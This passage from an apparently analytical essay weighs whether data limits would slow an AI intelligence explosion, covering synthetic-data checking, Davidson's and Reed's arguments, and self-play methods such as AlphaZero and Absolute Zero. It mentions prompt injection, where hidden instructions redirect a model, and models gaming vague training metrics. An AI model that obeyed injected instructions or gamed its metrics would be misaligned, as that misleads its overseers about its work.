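The formula has no term for checking. A person or a program has to check every candidate, including the ones the lab rejects. If the grader is a model as large as the generator and reads each candidate once, it performs about as many operations as the generator did, so the total compute roughly doubles. Running a program's tests may take much less compute than that, and running a long simulation may take much more.

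Errors in checking are more troublesome, because they make the data seem to need less compute. Suppose the generator solves 2 percent of its problems, and the grader accepts every correct solution but also 2 percent of the wrong ones. The grader then accepts about 4 percent of all attempts, so the formula gives half as much compute per kept solution as it would with a perfect grader, but half of the kept solutions are wrong. To reduce that share to a tenth, the grader could accept only about one in 450 wrong solutions. Harder tasks need stricter graders, and a forecaster who watches only the acceptance rate could think the generator had improved when the grader had become less accurate.

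Labs can pay people to check the data, but this is a labor cost, which doesn't fall as chips get cheaper. If each solution in the example is 1,000 tokens long, the dataset contains a billion solutions. Checking a random 1 percent of them, at five minutes each, would take more than 800,000 hours, or about 400 people working for a year. A much smaller sample would be enough to estimate the error rate, but checking only that sample would leave nearly all the errors in place.

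Some kinds of data require experts who are scarce. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, a company that builds reinforcement learning environments for AI companies, told Transformer that human expertise is a severe bottleneck. One of the company's projects trains models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. This work requires experts in attacking AI systems, and McIntyre says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He isn't a neutral source, because his company sells that expertise, but hiring such experts is a cost that the inference bill doesn't include.

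Inference also cannot supply every kind of information. A model can work out the consequences of the information it already has, which can go very far in mathematics, but running it longer won't reveal what is in a company's private records or how an untested drug behaves in the body. When a lab generates many attempts and keeps the few that pass a test, the test adds information that the generator lacked. In mathematics, a proof checker can provide this test using only some compute. For the drug, a model could write a million plausible trial results, and the formula would predict the compute required quite well, but the lab couldn't know which results to keep until someone ran the trial.

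## The argument that data limits delay an intelligence explosion but do not stop it

An AI lab can test a new training method on its own computers by training a small model with it and measuring the result, without waiting for an outside institution such as a hospital to run a trial. Tom Davidson emphasizes this advantage in a September 2026 essay for Forethought. He accepts that data limits would slow a software intelligence explosion, but argues that each round of improvement would still take less time than the one before.

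### Why an explosion may not need more data

Training datasets have grown by orders of magnitude, but that growth couldn't continue in a software intelligence explosion, because a lab with a fixed stock of chips can't train on ever more tokens. Davidson replies that forecasts of an explosion extrapolate software progress, not data growth. Software progress means reaching the same capability with less compute and less data. The experiments behind that progress required more and more compute, but researchers could reuse the same data in each one.

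Davidson does expect a one-time increase in the quantity of data. Today a model may take hundreds or thousands of steps before it receives a score. Scoring the intermediate steps, known as process-based feedback, would give it more to learn from in each task.

This answers the simplest worry about data quantity, but estimates of past software progress mostly measure savings in compute, even though software progress by definition includes savings in data. Davidson is unsure how much the sample efficiency of language models has improved, and they still learn from five or six orders of magnitude more tokens than a person processes in a lifetime. Davidson also thinks better data may explain a large part of the measured gains, so a forecast that extrapolates those gains assumes that data quality will keep improving.

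When a model is bad at some part of AI research, the lab can study the failure where it happens. If its models struggle to work out why a training run has become unstable, for example, the lab has logs of past runs, engineers who fixed them, and new runs for testing the next model. It can have its models think at length to write good demonstrations, then build practice tasks around the cases the models get wrong. Human experts can help until AI surpasses them, which Davidson expects fairly late in the explosion. Davidson made an earlier version of this point in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, observing that labs both build the models and produce the data on how people do AI research.

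Access helps with some skills more than others. A lab sees thousands of bugs a week, but it does few very large training runs, and it may take months to learn that a research direction was a poor choice.

Davidson's other main argument is that a learning algorithm can be far more general than any network it produces. The algorithm behind DeepMind's AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, although a network that has learned chess can't play Go. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, and people now use it to study string theory. Automated researchers could therefore develop sample-efficient algorithms on some digital tasks, test them on very different ones, such as a video game or an obscure government IT system, and keep those that transfer.

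These examples show that learning algorithms work in new domains, but not that they need little data there. A Transformer still needs a great many images to learn to label them. Davidson's plan requires the sample efficiency itself to transfer, and the tests on unfamiliar tasks would at least measure whether it does.

Davidson sees four ways to reach human sample efficiency:

- better algorithms for training from scratch
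- better in-context learning, in which a model picks up a skill from material in front of it while its weights stay fixed
- synthetic data that stretches a small amount of real data further
- a search for entirely new approaches

Davidson is unsure about training from scratch, but expects some combination of the four approaches to succeed. The human brain shows that such data efficiency is possible, but not how long automated researchers would take to achieve it.

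### The human-quality ceiling

Most data that labs use today is human work or closely derived from it. Davidson calls the best data labs could easily get this way the human-quality ceiling. An expert's step-by-step recording of how to design a machine learning experiment is at about this level, as is an environment in which a model must rebuild a complex program that people wrote. A good undergraduate's demonstration is below the ceiling, and a superintelligent system's would be above it.

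Past improvements brought training data closer to the quality of the best human work. Labs filtered out bad text, and companies that sell training data replaced crowd workers with credentialed experts. In both cases the good material already existed, on the internet or in experts' heads, and the lab had to extract it. To go beyond the best human work, models have to create material that doesn't exist yet. They have to write better demonstrations than any they have seen, and build environments that teach them to make better software than anyone has made.

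Davidson expects this to be harder but possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. An engineer can ask for a program that runs twice as fast as the best existing version without knowing how to write one, then time each attempt. A successful attempt would be above the ceiling, since no person could have produced it. Experts already build some environments like this.

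Davidson points out that data in many areas is already close to the ceiling, so if software progress in those areas hasn't slowed, data limits will probably cause only a small slowdown. But elsewhere in the Forethought essay, Davidson leans towards the view that the difficulty arrives abruptly, when labs have to switch from extracting data to constructing it. If so, labs would notice little difficulty as they approached the ceiling, and smooth progress so far would be weak evidence about what happens above it.

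### Iterated distillation and amplification

Davidson would have models think for much longer than usual to produce better demonstrations than any human can provide. This is the core idea of iterated distillation and amplification, a training scheme that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed. Amplification means giving a model extra resources for a task, such as more time, tools, or many copies of itself to share the work. Distillation means training a new model to produce the amplified result directly. The lab then repeats the process with the new model.

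Suppose a model has to choose the more informative of two experiments, and is right 60 percent of the time when it answers immediately. (The percentages here are invented.) When the lab lets it argue for both options, run small tests, and have other copies look for mistakes, it is right 75 percent of the time. The lab trains a successor on these better answers, and the successor is right 72 percent of the time when it answers immediately. With the same extra time, the successor might reach 83 percent, and those answers become the training data for the next model. AlphaZero improved in a similar way, by searching through possible moves to find better ones than its network first suggested, then training the network on the results.

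The scheme fails if extra thinking doesn't improve the answers. When all the copies share a blind spot, they approve one another's mistakes and the successor learns them. The small tests in the example help because their results don't depend on the copies' judgments. Distillation must also preserve most of the gain, or each round starts where the last one did.

Amplified data takes a lot of compute to generate. If every demonstration takes a hundred times the usual amount of thinking, each token of finished demonstration takes about a hundred times the usual compute, not counting the demonstrations the lab discards. Human experts can mostly demonstrate their skill at normal working speed, which is why Davidson thinks progress will be slower without them.

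### The paradigm tax

Even if AI systems become very good at today's AI research, their own discoveries could make them worse at it. Davidson dates the start of an intelligence explosion to when a company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Humans and AI together might then do about ten times as much cognitive work as the humans alone, since people could leave the execution to AI and spend their time planning. If cognitive work accounts for half of research progress and compute for the rest, software progress would be roughly three times as fast (the square root of ten).

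AI systems at this stage would be fast, numerous and knowledgeable, but Davidson expects them to need far more data than a person to learn something new. They would have matched human researchers partly because people had written millions of posts and tutorials about current methods, and billions of lines of code that use them. When AI invents a successor to the Transformer, no such material will exist for it. AI systems could then fall back below human level at research on the new architecture.

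Davidson calls this the paradigm tax. Adding the AI-written paper on a new technique to the next model's training data would help little, because today's models don't learn much from one paper. They understand the Transformer because they have seen it explained, used and debugged in a huge variety of contexts. A lab would have to generate similarly varied material for each new technique, and models often learn less from synthetic data than from human data. Alternatively, the lab could improve sample efficiency so that its models need less material, or it could keep to techniques they already understand and miss some of the better ones.

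Davidson considers the objection that AI systems with poor sample efficiency could never reach parity because some parts of AI research have so little data. Davidson replies that in practice humans would keep doing those parts, and that without humans, AI systems would get through them clumsily, with constant testing and a lot of thinking, and make up the loss elsewhere. In the longer run, Davidson expects AI to be better than people at learning new paradigms, because thousands of copies of a model can practise a new technique in parallel before any human has had time to build up years of experience with it.

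### Is the handicap the same at every stage?

In an example from the Forethought essay, AI without data limits takes four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With data limits, the same steps take six months and a month and a half. Because both steps take 50 percent longer, the second step is still a quarter as long as the first, and progress still accelerates.

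To see how much depends on that condition, suppose each step takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, which corresponds to returns to software research (r) of about 2. If the first step takes one unit of time, all the steps together take 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 units. The table compares this case with a constant handicap of 1.5 and with handicaps that grow by a factor of 1.2 or 1.5 at each step.

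| Step | No data limits | Constant 1.5 | Compounding by 1.2 | Compounding by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 1.74 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1.82 |
| First five steps | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| All steps | 3.3 | 5.0 | 7.5 | no limit |

A constant handicap raises the total time from 3.3 to 5, but each step is still shorter than the last. If the handicap instead grows by 50 percent per step, each step takes 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times as long as the last, and progress stops accelerating. The break-even point is growth of about 43 percent per step.

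If the feedback loop is weaker, a handicap that grows much more slowly could end acceleration. At an r of 1.2, the lowest of the central estimates that Chan and colleagues use, each step takes about 89 percent as long as the one before, so a handicap that grows by little more than 12 percent per step would be enough.

It could be hard to tell early on whether the handicap from data limits is constant or compounds. If data limits first appear at the second step, with a handicap of 1.5, that step takes 1.05 units in both cases. The cases differ only from the third step, which takes 0.74 units if the handicap is constant and 1.10 if it compounds.

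Davidson expects a constant handicap because once AI is above the ceiling, no further step can draw on a stock of better human data. This is true, but replacing the lost data may not be equally hard at each step. The handicap is constant only if, as the skills become more advanced, constructing data stays harder than extracting it by the same factor.

That factor might grow because checking gets harder. On harder tasks, models make more errors and the errors are more difficult to spot, until eventually no human expert can audit even a sample. The next model learns the errors that get through, then writes and grades the data for its successor. Tasks may also become more expensive to solve. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes each successive task as costing more as the price of scaling rises, though this is an observation about scaling in general. Finally, extra thinking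 may have diminishing returns, so each round of amplification would need more of it for the same gain.

However, the models that make the data also improve and need less compute to run. Suppose each step doubles software efficiency, halving the compute needed for a given amount of thinking. If each round of demonstrations takes 1.5 times as much thinking as the last, the lab can still finish it in 75 percent of the time the last one took. Rounds get longer only if the thinking required more than doubles at each step. A handicap that compounds by 1.5 is therefore a strong assumption, at least where thinking takes up most of the time. It is a weaker assumption for experiments that take a fixed time to run, because more efficient thinking doesn't shorten them.

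Davidson also describes a version in which the ceiling eventually speeds up progress. If data becomes gradually harder to improve as it nears the ceiling, past progress already reflects a small added difficulty each year. Above the ceiling that difficulty stops growing, so r would be higher than the historical trend implies. Davidson prefers the version with a single jump. Neither version includes a difficulty that keeps growing above the ceiling. Such a difficulty would end acceleration, and Davidson has no measurements that rule it out.

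Davidson gives two slightly different accounts of the paradigm tax. In the essay's summary, the tax recurs, because each new paradigm arrives without a body of writing about it and requires about the same extra effort. In the main text, the tax disappears once labs have learning methods that can master a new idea from little material. Progress accelerates in both accounts, and faster in the second. It is also possible that AI would learn a third paradigm from a shaky grasp of the second, and that its misunderstandings would accumulate. Many people wrote about the Transformer and corrected one another, and text from a single family of models may lack that protection.

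### How long the delay might be

Davidson would be surprised if these slowdowns made the explosion take more than twice as long. This is a judgment, but it can be compared with the figures above. Over five steps at a ratio of 0.7, a handicap that compounds by about 1.3 per step would double the total time, so the estimate allows for some compounding. It is harder to reconcile with two large handicaps at once. If the ceiling and the paradigm tax each made every step 1.5 times as long, together they would make it 2.25 times as long.

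An intelligence explosion that took twice as long might still be very fast. In earlier estimates for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden thought that AI progress over a year could easily average more than three times its recent pace, and potentially more than ten times. If ten years of progress took two years instead of one, progress would still be five times the recent pace.

The estimate covers only the explosion itself. Davidson concedes that data limits might significantly delay the automation of AI research, which has to happen before the explosion. One reason is that little material demonstrates research taste, the judgment of which ideas are worth pursuing. If skills learned through reinforcement learning continue to transfer poorly to other tasks, labs may have to record researchers' screens to fill such gaps.

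More recent evidence suggests that any such delay may be modest. After three months inside Anthropic, METR reported in November 2026 that the company's progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed most of the increase to AI. Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that full automation is closer than he had thought. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific ones. The doubling also doesn't show how much data work it required.

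Davidson thinks that whether progress would then accelerate on fixed hardware "could still go either way", mainly because compute may limit it. Davidson has become less worried about scale-dependent innovations since September, and *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes their effect as small. Davidson reached the same conclusion about data in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with James Tillman.

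### Replies and related objections

A reader commenting on the newsletter version of the Forethought essay argued that an intelligence explosion may be difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do, because research taste has to keep up with a moving field. Davidson assumes that AI can reach parity before it learns that efficiently, by being stronger in other ways. If the reader is right, data limits delay the start of the explosion for longer, but the paradigm tax mostly goes away, because AI that learns as efficiently as a person could learn a new technique from a few papers.

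The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was until recently a prominent sceptic, and the publication *Transformer* quoted his suspicion that models would need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, because labs mainly want to know whether a method makes training more efficient, and they can measure that. AI has made rapid progress on well-defined mathematical problems by trying many approaches and combining known ideas, and Patel thinks AI research rewards the same abilities. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the Transformer architecture two years earlier. If new techniques are often combinations of old ones, existing human writing already covers much of what AI would need to understand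 them, and the paradigm tax would be smaller than Davidson suggests.

Cindy Wu objected to Patel's essay that defining a good metric is most of the work, and that labs need data and environments to turn vague goals into something a model can't game. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) proposes several measures that don't depend on any particular paradigm, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. These measures are useful for comparing finished systems, but using them as training signals for research takes a lot of compute, because scoring eight attempts at a new learning algorithm requires eight training runs, even if each is small.

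Patel also argues that machine learning researchers made most of the improvements in pretraining data themselves, through better filtering and synthetic data, without expertise in other fields. Automated researchers could presumably do the same. But a filter can only select the best of the existing data. Davidson's ceiling therefore limits how much filtering can help, and further improvements would have to come from synthetic data.

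A more basic objection is that progress might not accelerate even without data limits. The writer Ramez Naam says in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a smaller shortfall, less than a factor of two if engineers' self-reports are read generously. If each step would take longer than the last even with unlimited data, the same would be true with a constant handicap, so Davidson's argument would give no reason to expect an explosion.

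Before Davidson's essay appeared, Tom Reed told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be weakest at new paradigms. Davidson's paradigm tax applies after AI has invented a new technique and has to learn to use it well. Reed doubts that AI would be good at inventing such techniques, and more synthetic examples of a technique can't help a lab that hasn't thought of it.

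## The argument that the missing data exists only outside the lab

Even if automated researchers do turn out to be good at inventing new techniques, Reed doesn't expect them to become good at much else from inside a data centre. The title of his May 2026 essay refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A lab cut off from the rest of the economy would improve its models against its own tests, and their scores would rise without a matching rise in their ability to do real work. Reed warns readers to expect "bombastic claims" and describes one of the premises as partly a guess.

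### Reed's chain of premises

The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems get good at most skills only by practising them.
2. For most kinds of work, AI companies have nothing for their models to practise on.
3. Better sample efficiency doesn't fix this, because in most cases the relevant data doesn't exist.
4. Simulations and synthetic data don't fix it either.
5. The data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy.

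Reed supports the first step by pointing to how uneven AI skills are. Models outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam when they were far from able to practise law, and they consistently lost at tic-tac-toe. Mechanize, a company that builds reinforcement learning environments, describes an engineer spending a week building each environment to fix a single observed failure. Reed argues that if reinforcement learning produced general ability, AI companies would have shown it by now. This is fair evidence about current methods, but a week of an engineer's time costs little for a lab that spends billions, so labs might buy such fixes even if each one carried over moderately well to other tasks.

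The second step depends on the difference between describing a job and doing it. The internet contains plenty of advice on negotiating or managing a company, but hardly any step-by-step records of people doing either. Reed compares training on this advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception, because the text programmers write is the work itself. Reed guesses that without the internet, AI's current coding ability would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour to produce, and thinks most other work is now in the position coding would have been in.

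"Doesn't exist" covers three different situations, however. A bank's loan files exist, but the bank keeps them private. Nobody has recorded how a good nurse decides which patient to see first, but a hospital could start doing so now. Nobody can record how customers respond to a product before it goes on sale. A lab could buy the first kind of data and pay someone to record the second, so the claim that a lab has to act in the world to get data is strongest for the third.

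### Why a simulation might not be enough

One of Reed's two objections to simulated practice is that a lab can't tell whether a model has improved at a skill if it never sees the model use that skill in the real world. For example, a future Claude would struggle to tell whether a new training method had made its successor better at winning a presidential election. Even in coding, where checking is easiest, automatic graders accept many changes that a project's maintainers would reject. The problem is smaller when the lab itself uses the model's work, as it does with code and, Reed adds, with some marketing, communications and legal work.

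The other objection comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring together knowledge that no central planner could collect, though Reed notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point first. For example, when a town is about to get its first late train, a café owner by the station has to decide whether to stay open until midnight and what to charge for soup. No dataset contains the answer, because nobody in the town has ever come home by train at that hour. The passengers don't know either. Some who expect to stop for soup will walk straight home, and others will stop because a friend did. If the café does well, a rival may open across the road and change the answer again. A model that had read everything written before the first train ran might estimate 20 to 200 customers a night, but a few weeks of late opening would give a much better estimate.

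The example also shows a weakness in the argument. An experienced café owner doesn't know the number either, but knows how to find out, for instance by opening late for a month and trying two prices. A lab could have a model practise this in thousands of simulated towns with different invented customers, so that no single guess about demand works in all of them. The model would still need some real trading to learn about a particular town, but so would a person. The lab would also have to know whether its invented customers vary in the ways real ones do, which is Reed's first objection again. It could test this on a small number of real businesses, which probably takes far less data than teaching the skill from scratch.

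Reed credits Herbie Bradley with the point that work changes as companies adopt AI, so a lab may be unable to collect data on the next task to automate until it has deployed AI on the current one. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raises a related problem. He doubts that "running a successful company" is a fixed skill, because success requires an edge over rivals, who would have the same AI. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, agrees that the standard for success would rise, but replies that people running companies without AI might still be unable to compete.

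### Impossible, or only slow

Reed claims that even an arbitrarily intelligent system couldn't simulate some of the missing data. A weaker claim is that gathering this data takes months or years, which Reed illustrated to Transformer with the example of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Reed suspects that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera, narrated the job and answered the AI's questions, a lab would need months of recordings to begin, its first attempt would fail, and learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. Such delays could add several years to an AI takeoff.

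Even if only the weak claim is true, AI could master research well before it masters most other work. Companies with useful records would also have more bargaining power than they realise, as Reed thinks they do, because a lab in a hurry would pay a lot to save a year.

The strong claim is needed to conclude that an isolated lab could never reach superintelligence in every field. But it doesn't show that the data must come from widespread deployment, because recordings of people at work are neither simulated nor a result of deploying AI. Reed concedes in a footnote that a lab could build its own factories and hire workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He answers that this would be slow and expensive, which is the weak claim.

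Reed also suggests that AI policy may focus too much on how companies use AI internally for research. That requires the further assumption that a system skilled only at research, coding and similar digital work couldn't do great harm. In her conversation with Narayanan, Cotra worries about where the first explosive consequences might occur, and those don't require AI to have mastered every job.

### Recording people at work

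Davidson accepts in the Forethought essay that a lab would still lack data on most jobs after an intelligence explosion. He expects its AI to be at least as sample-efficient as a person by then, so it wouldn't need much data. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras, which would give AI about 300 years of experience within four months.

Whether recordings of people at work are enough depends almost entirely on sample efficiency, or how much experience the AI needs to learn a job. Suppose a person takes five years to learn one. A thousand workers produce five years of recordings in about two days. If the AI needs ten thousand times as much experience as a person, the same workers would have to record for fifty years. Money is less of an obstacle. If each participant received $10,000 (an invented figure), recording a thousand workers in each of a thousand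 jobs would cost $10 billion, a fifth of OpenAI's estimated compute commitment for 2026.

Today's systems are much closer to the inefficient case. According to Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if we include the teenager's 16 years of everyday experience with the physical world, that is three or four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla needed for their self-driving cars.

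Larger models won't close the gap by themselves. In the formula behind Chinchilla scaling, a model's error at predicting text is

error = floor + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of data, and A and B are constants. When a lab balances the two to make the best use of its compute, the middle term is about 0.82 times the last one. An infinitely large model would have no middle term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 before the error got worse. That lets the lab reduce its data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, which is far too little to close the gap between people and models. Davidson's plan therefore needs a different learning method.

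Even with such a method, 300 years of parallel recordings would miss most of the delayed outcomes that people see over a long career. A thousand loan officers make many loans in four months, but hardly any of those loans will have gone bad by then. The bank's old files would show which earlier loans failed, though often not why the officer approved them. For some skills, no such files exist. Transformer gives the example of running a company successfully for decades. It also notes that both sides mostly agree that experiments that must run one after another would still cause delays. A better learner can learn more from each result but still has to wait for it.

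Recordings also miss some of what experts know. A camera shows that a mechanic replaced a part, but not the noise that made the mechanic suspect it. Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs told Transformer that recordings of experts at work are likely to be too unstructured for current training methods, and that rushing would "just produce slop". Davidson answers that people learn from messy data, and a learner as efficient as a person could too. But apprentices also try the job themselves, make mistakes that no expert would make, and have someone correct them. Davidson expects AI to have to shadow a worker in this way to learn skills specific to one role, and expects that to be slower.

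### Whether firms would share their data

A company that gives its records to an AI lab may be helping to train its competitors' AI. According to Davidson's Forethought essay, companies that sell AI to businesses currently win customers by promising never to train on their data.

He thinks two kinds of deal could overcome this. A lab could buy a firm's data for more than all the firm's expected future profits, perhaps paying in its own shares, because the lab could use what it learned across the whole economy. Or the lab could train a model on the firm's data and license the model only to that firm.

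Either deal could fail. Executives may want to keep running their own business or wait for a better price, and they may not trust the lab to keep its word. Employees may resist being recorded by the AI that would replace them, and the law may delay some uses of customer data. Davidson thinks such resistance is fragile in competitive industries, because once one company adopts AI, the others will find it very hard to hold out. In the Forethought essay, he guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in those industries within a year of the explosion. Courts, public hospitals and government agencies would face less pressure, because their users can't easily switch to a faster rival.

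An exclusive licence also gives up much of the benefit of pooling. If a firm has twenty people in a given job, four months of recording produces less than seven years of experience. That might be plenty for a learner as efficient as a person, but far too little for one that needs a hundred times as much. Current training methods also pose a technical problem. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese report on a panel discussion that Patel hosted, describes Charlie O'Neill's experience at Baseten, a company that provides tools for training models. After hundreds of small updates from supervised training, models start to lose general abilities. Reinforcement learning preserves those abilities better but adds little new knowledge.

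### The comparison with self-driving cars

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that people should treat AI as a tool they can keep under control, offer self-driving cars as a precedent. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, while Waymo's line of development goes back 20 years, with painstaking field trials at every stage. In slides for a talk, Narayanan concludes more generally that learning from the internet is over and AI now has to learn by doing.

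Engineers working on self-driving cars needed data to teach the cars to drive, and more data to show that they were safe. In the United States, human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To be 95 percent confident that its cars do at least as well, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of a thousand cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would take three years. A perfect learner would need less data to learn to drive, but it would still have to drive those miles to show that it was safe. Teenagers get licences with far less evidence, so part of the delay comes from the higher standard people apply to machines.

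The comparison therefore fits surgery or flying better than bookkeeping, where mistakes usually do little harm and are easy to reverse. Narayanan makes a similar distinction in his conversation with Cotra. He finds AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop, partly because a flawed report does less harm than a wrong purchase. The history also comes from a period when learning methods needed a lot of data and the engineers were human, so it doesn't directly test Davidson's prediction about what would follow an intelligence explosion. Narayanan accepts that convincing simulations, or strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, would count against his view.

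Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, was asked on Patel's panel for the most likely reason that no intelligence explosion would have happened by 2036. According to 张, Millidge said that AI might excel on every benchmark and still fail to transfer from simulation to reality.

### How Patel, Lambert and Erdil see the timing

Before his recent change of mind, Patel argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that labs need expert demonstrations in every field, because reinforcement learning can't get started on tasks that a model never solves. As evidence, he cited job advertisements from the data companies Mercor and Surge, which were hiring people to turn old documents into polished Word files and hiring lawyers to write realistic merger reviews. He wrote that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. He also acknowledged that labs might not mind, since they can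 spread the cost of teaching a common task over billions of uses.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) presented a dilemma. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is little point in training them on one piece of software after another. If they won't, human-level AI isn't close. His November 2026 position suggests a way out: train models heavily in one field, AI research, and have them invent models that learn better.

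Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He cites AI's progress in mathematics, METR's report on Anthropic, and figures from the labs. Over one summer, the OpenAI researchers who use AI most went from about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

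Patel still describes GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. His new forecast relies on automated researchers making as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic have the same limitation. People with longer timelines mostly dispute the next step, from superhuman AI researchers to systems that match top experts in every field, because it may require data from other fields.

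Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, has changed his view less. In a 2025 Interconnects post responding to the AI 2027 scenario, he argued that several obstacles would prevent an intelligence explosion. He wrote that much of AI research consists of looking through data and following intuitions, and he doubted that AI would do this well. For example, his team had found that a small synthetic dataset for following instructions also improved a model's mathematics and reasoning, which he called a lucky find. He expected reinforcement learning to spread to new real-world fields as slowly as robotics had progressed, partly because real systems keep changing and models need retraining just to keep up. A commenter replied that AI 2027 already assumed that going from superhuman coding to superhuman research, including the messy parts, would take about five years of unaided human research.

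Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, now finds it reasonable to expect AI to automate pretraining research within two or three years, including the selection of data for the current class of models. That would remove part of one constraint on AI progress. But he still expects models to remain similar in nature, and much of the near-term gain to come from running existing tools for longer.

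Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed about the likelihood of a software intelligence explosion in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November 2026. Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of one occurring over the next three years with a roughly fixed amount of non-synthetic data, because he finds the evidence for such a strong feedback loop insufficient. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent and expects the data inefficiency of current systems to "melt away relatively quickly" once progress accelerates.

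Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Patel reports that Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by 2027, and robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by then. By Narayanan's standard, beating the games would mean little unless the skill carried over to open-ended work.

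## Self-play experiments, from board games to language models

Narayanan doubts whether skill at games carries over to other work, and researchers can test this. In self-play, the learner supplies its own opponents or problems, so nobody has to collect examples. The method produced superhuman board game players years before researchers applied it to language model reasoning.

### TD-Gammon and AlphaZero

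In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM had a neural network called TD-Gammon play backgammon against itself. The network estimated the chance of winning from each position. After each move, training shifted the estimate for the previous position towards the estimate for the new one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. After about 1.5 million games, one version lost to former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. Tesauro had given it some hand-designed ways of describing a position, but no human games to imitate.

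DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go starting from random play. Its training repeats four steps:

1. The network looks at a position and gives each legal move a probability, along with an estimate of who will win.
2. A search then explores how the game might continue, 800 times per move, using the network to decide which lines to follow and how good the resulting positions are.
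3. AlphaZero plays a move that the search favours, and continues like this until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the search's preferences and its estimate moves towards the actual result.

Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 50 percent and another 10 percent, but the search finds that the first loses a queen four moves later. The search then mostly explores the second move, and training raises that move's probability. Next time, the network favors the second move before any search, and the search can look further ahead from there.

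In its 2018 paper in *Science*, DeepMind reported that AlphaZero's chess run took about nine hours and 44 million games. The run used 5,000 chips to generate the games and 16 newer ones to train the network. The two kinds of chip aren't directly comparable, but nearly all the computing power clearly went into making data. Producing that data took only compute, which is true of data in general under the single-input picture.

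This was possible for two reasons. AlphaZero had the exact rules of each game, so its search could calculate the position after any sequence of moves without error. The rules also determined who won, so no person had to judge who had played better. In a business negotiation, no program can calculate how the other side will respond to an offer, and people may disagree afterwards about who did well.

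### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses Python as a partial substitute for a board game's rules and winners. One language model acts as both a proposer, which writes coding tasks, and a solver, which attempts them.

Each task consists of a program, an input and the program's output for that input. For example, the program might sort a list and return the second item. With the input 5, 2, 9, the output is 5. The solver gets part of the task and has to work out the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

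Before a task enters training, Python runs the program twice. The system rejects the task if the program crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives different outputs. Otherwise the output becomes the correct answer, so the model can set a problem without knowing the solution. Python also checks the solver's answer, which scores 1 if it is right.

The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

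reward = 1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1

reward = 0, if s is exactly 0 or 1

A task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns the proposer 0.75, and one solved in seven of eight earns 0.125. Trivial and impossible tasks earn nothing. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest tasks that the solver gets right at least once, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours tasks of moderate difficulty.

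The process started with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The table gives average scores on coding and mathematics benchmarks before and after training.

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
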